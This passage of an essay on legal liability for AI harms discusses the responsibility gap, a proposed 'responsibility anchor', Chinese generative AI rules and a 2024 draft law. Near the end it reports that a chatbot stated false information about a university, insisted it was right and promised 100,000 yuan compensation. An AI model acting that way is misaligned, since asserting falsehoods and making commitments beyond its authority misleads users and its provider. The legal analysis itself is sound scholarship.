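Weaver's deer is an example of what philosophers and lawyers call a responsibility gap, in which an AI system causes harm and no human seems to have been enough in control or at fault to deserve blame. Supporters of AI personhood use the gap to argue that only the machine is left to hold responsible.

The gap depends partly on local law. Shen reports that, under the prevailing reading of Article 76, the car's side is liable without fault for a collision with a pedestrian. A blameless pedestrian is therefore owed compensation by a human even if no one did anything wrong. Zheng Zhifeng and some others prefer to presume fault, which would let a careful driver avoid liability by disproving it. In a collision between two cars, liability depends on fault, so the passenger with the broken arm could be left without a claim under the traffic rules. The 2019 article would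 make the producers of driverless cars fully liable, which would give that passenger someone to sue.

Another of Weaver's examples shows that some gaps have little to do with AI. During a routine gallbladder operation, an artery tears because of a weakness that no examination could have revealed. The AI surgeon repairs it and, with the supervising doctor's agreement, stops the operation because the patient has lost so much blood. The patient spends two more weeks in hospital waiting for another attempt. A human surgeon who did the same would not have been negligent either, and the patient would ordinarily have borne the loss. One can argue that such patients deserve compensation, but the argument applies equally to patients with human surgeons.

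Liability without fault compensates the victim but doesn't make anyone blameworthy. Civil law often imposes such liability, for instance when an employer must pay for harm caused by an employee's carelessness. Han's principle is easiest to defend as a claim about who must answer for harm and pay compensation. If it meant that some human always deserves blame, it would be false in the deer case.

Mingdong He objects in *The Responsibility Anchor* (2026) that writers on the responsibility gap, personhood and compensation funds all assume there is something for liability to attach to, when they should first ask whether a penalty could take anything away from the AI. If it couldn't, the AI's responsibility is nominal, like that of the electronic person whose fund is empty.

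What is missing, in Mingdong He's terms, is a "responsibility anchor", a position where a penalty becomes the loss of whoever bears it. Seizing the chips or the model doesn't count, because that only confiscates a resource. An anchor has to meet four requirements:

- **Identity:** the entity that bears the penalty is the one that acted, and it persists over time.
- **Stake:** it has something to lose.
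- **Enforceability:** the authorities can actually impose the penalty.
- **Non-avoidability:** it cannot escape the penalty.

Unusually, Mingdong He holds that an AI has a stake if its ability to act depends on whatever the penalty affects, even if it does not feel the loss. An auditor can check this dependence without deciding whether the system is conscious. For example, a delivery robot might need a valid licence and a funded account for every trip, so a regulator could stop it by suspending the licence or emptying the account.

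Because AI models can be copied, Mingdong He ties identity to a register entry and an authorised operating unit, not to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Lawmakers could build this arrangement now, in four steps from existing law, and it would be in place if an AI with an inner life ever arrived. Mingdong He concludes that we should "give the machine a corpus, not a personhood".

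This supports Han's position on personhood but leaves open how far penalising the machine differs from penalising its operator. If a regulator suspends the delivery robot, the company loses the revenue, and any money in the account came from the company or its customers. For today's systems, the anchor looks like a precise way to put pressure on the operator, which is useful, but a human organisation is still responsible for the machine.

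The test also exposes a weakness in Han's principle. A person with no savings, or a shell company that leases its servers and owns nothing, can be a debtor in name only, just like a robot. Naming a responsible human is therefore not enough, and the three layers of insurance matter because they provide money to pay claims.

### From cars to generative AI

Generative AI produces text, images or other material on request, and its typical harms differ from those of a road accident. A chatbot may invent a criminal record for a real person or give wrong advice about a medicine. Its answer may involve one company that trained the model, another that built the service, and a user who typed the question. Han appears to have turned to this technology around 2023 in the article 生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与路径优化 ("Updating the Logic and Improving the Path of Generative AI Governance"), which approaches the subject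 through the relationship between humans and machines.

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023 and put most duties on the provider, the organisation that offers the service to the public. The provider is responsible for what the model generates, as a producer of online content would be. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop generating it, remove it, take steps such as retraining the model, and report it to the authorities. It must also accept complaints. The measures are largely administrative, so a user who wants compensation still has to rely on the Civil Code or other laws.

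Qin Ruibiao (秦瑞标, 2024), in *大模型时代生成式人工智能治理的逻辑更新与回应路径* ("Generative AI Governance in the Era of Large Models"), argues that these measures don't yet fit the industry. Their main tools, which are grading risks, holding platforms responsible and making algorithms transparent, come from an earlier generation of AI. Developers now build one large general model and sell access to it, and other firms add specific applications on top. The company that serves the public may therefore be unable to correct the model. A rule that always holds the provider liable makes it easy for the victim to bring a claim, but it needs a second rule that lets the provider recover money from the developer.

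Zhang and colleagues, whose group includes Han, spread the duties more widely in their 2024 draft. Under Article 7, developers, providers and users bear the "corresponding legal liabilities" for their own activities. The draft also specifies when they are liable for misuse. Article 9 requires developers and providers to assess and explain safety risks and to set up human supervision and audits. The opening chapter, which contains these principles, places no duty on an AI system and treats AI as something that people and organisations develop, provide and use. This fits Han's position, although nothing shows which drafter wrote which clause, and the draft has no legal force. Two academic proposals from the same year would instead give AI its own legal status, under a guardian or a supervisor.

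The draft also makes humans responsible for more than compensation. Under Article 35, people and organisations whose interests an AI product may significantly affect can ask for an explanation, reject a decision that AI alone made, and have the provider make it again with human participation. If a bank's software refuses someone a loan, for example, having a person look at the file may help the applicant more than money would. Article 33 requires the provider to tell users its name and contact details and the product's limits and risks, so they at least know whom to ask.

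The draft is weaker on insurance than the 2019 scheme for cars. Article 26 only encourages developers and providers to buy suitable cover. This is understandable, because insurers have long experience with road accidents and much less with chatbot errors. But because cover is optional, a victim may have a clear claim against a provider that cannot pay.

Chinese media reported around January 2026 that a user had sued a chatbot's provider in the Hangzhou Internet Court and lost. The user had asked the chatbot about a university and received false information. The chatbot insisted that it was right and offered 100,000 yuan in compensation if it was wrong. The court reportedly held that AI is not a civil subject and cannot declare an intention of its own, and that the chatbot's promise did not express the provider's intention either. It treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product,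 so the user had to show fault, and it found that the provider had taken reasonable care.

A Canadian tribunal reached a different result in 2024, after Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Air Canada's chatbot was there to answer questions about the airline's own fares, whereas the Hangzhou provider offered a general assistant that was discussing a university the provider did not run.

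Neither decision required the machine to be a legal subject, but denying it that status did not guarantee that a human would pay. Under a fault rule, a user who suffers a serious loss from a chatbot gets nothing if the provider was careful, much as the pedestrian gets nothing more once the electronic person's fund is empty. The 2019 article avoided this result for driverless cars by making the producer fully liable. To extend that protection to chatbot users, lawmakers would have to decide which of a chatbot's many errors deserve compensation even when the provider is not at fault.
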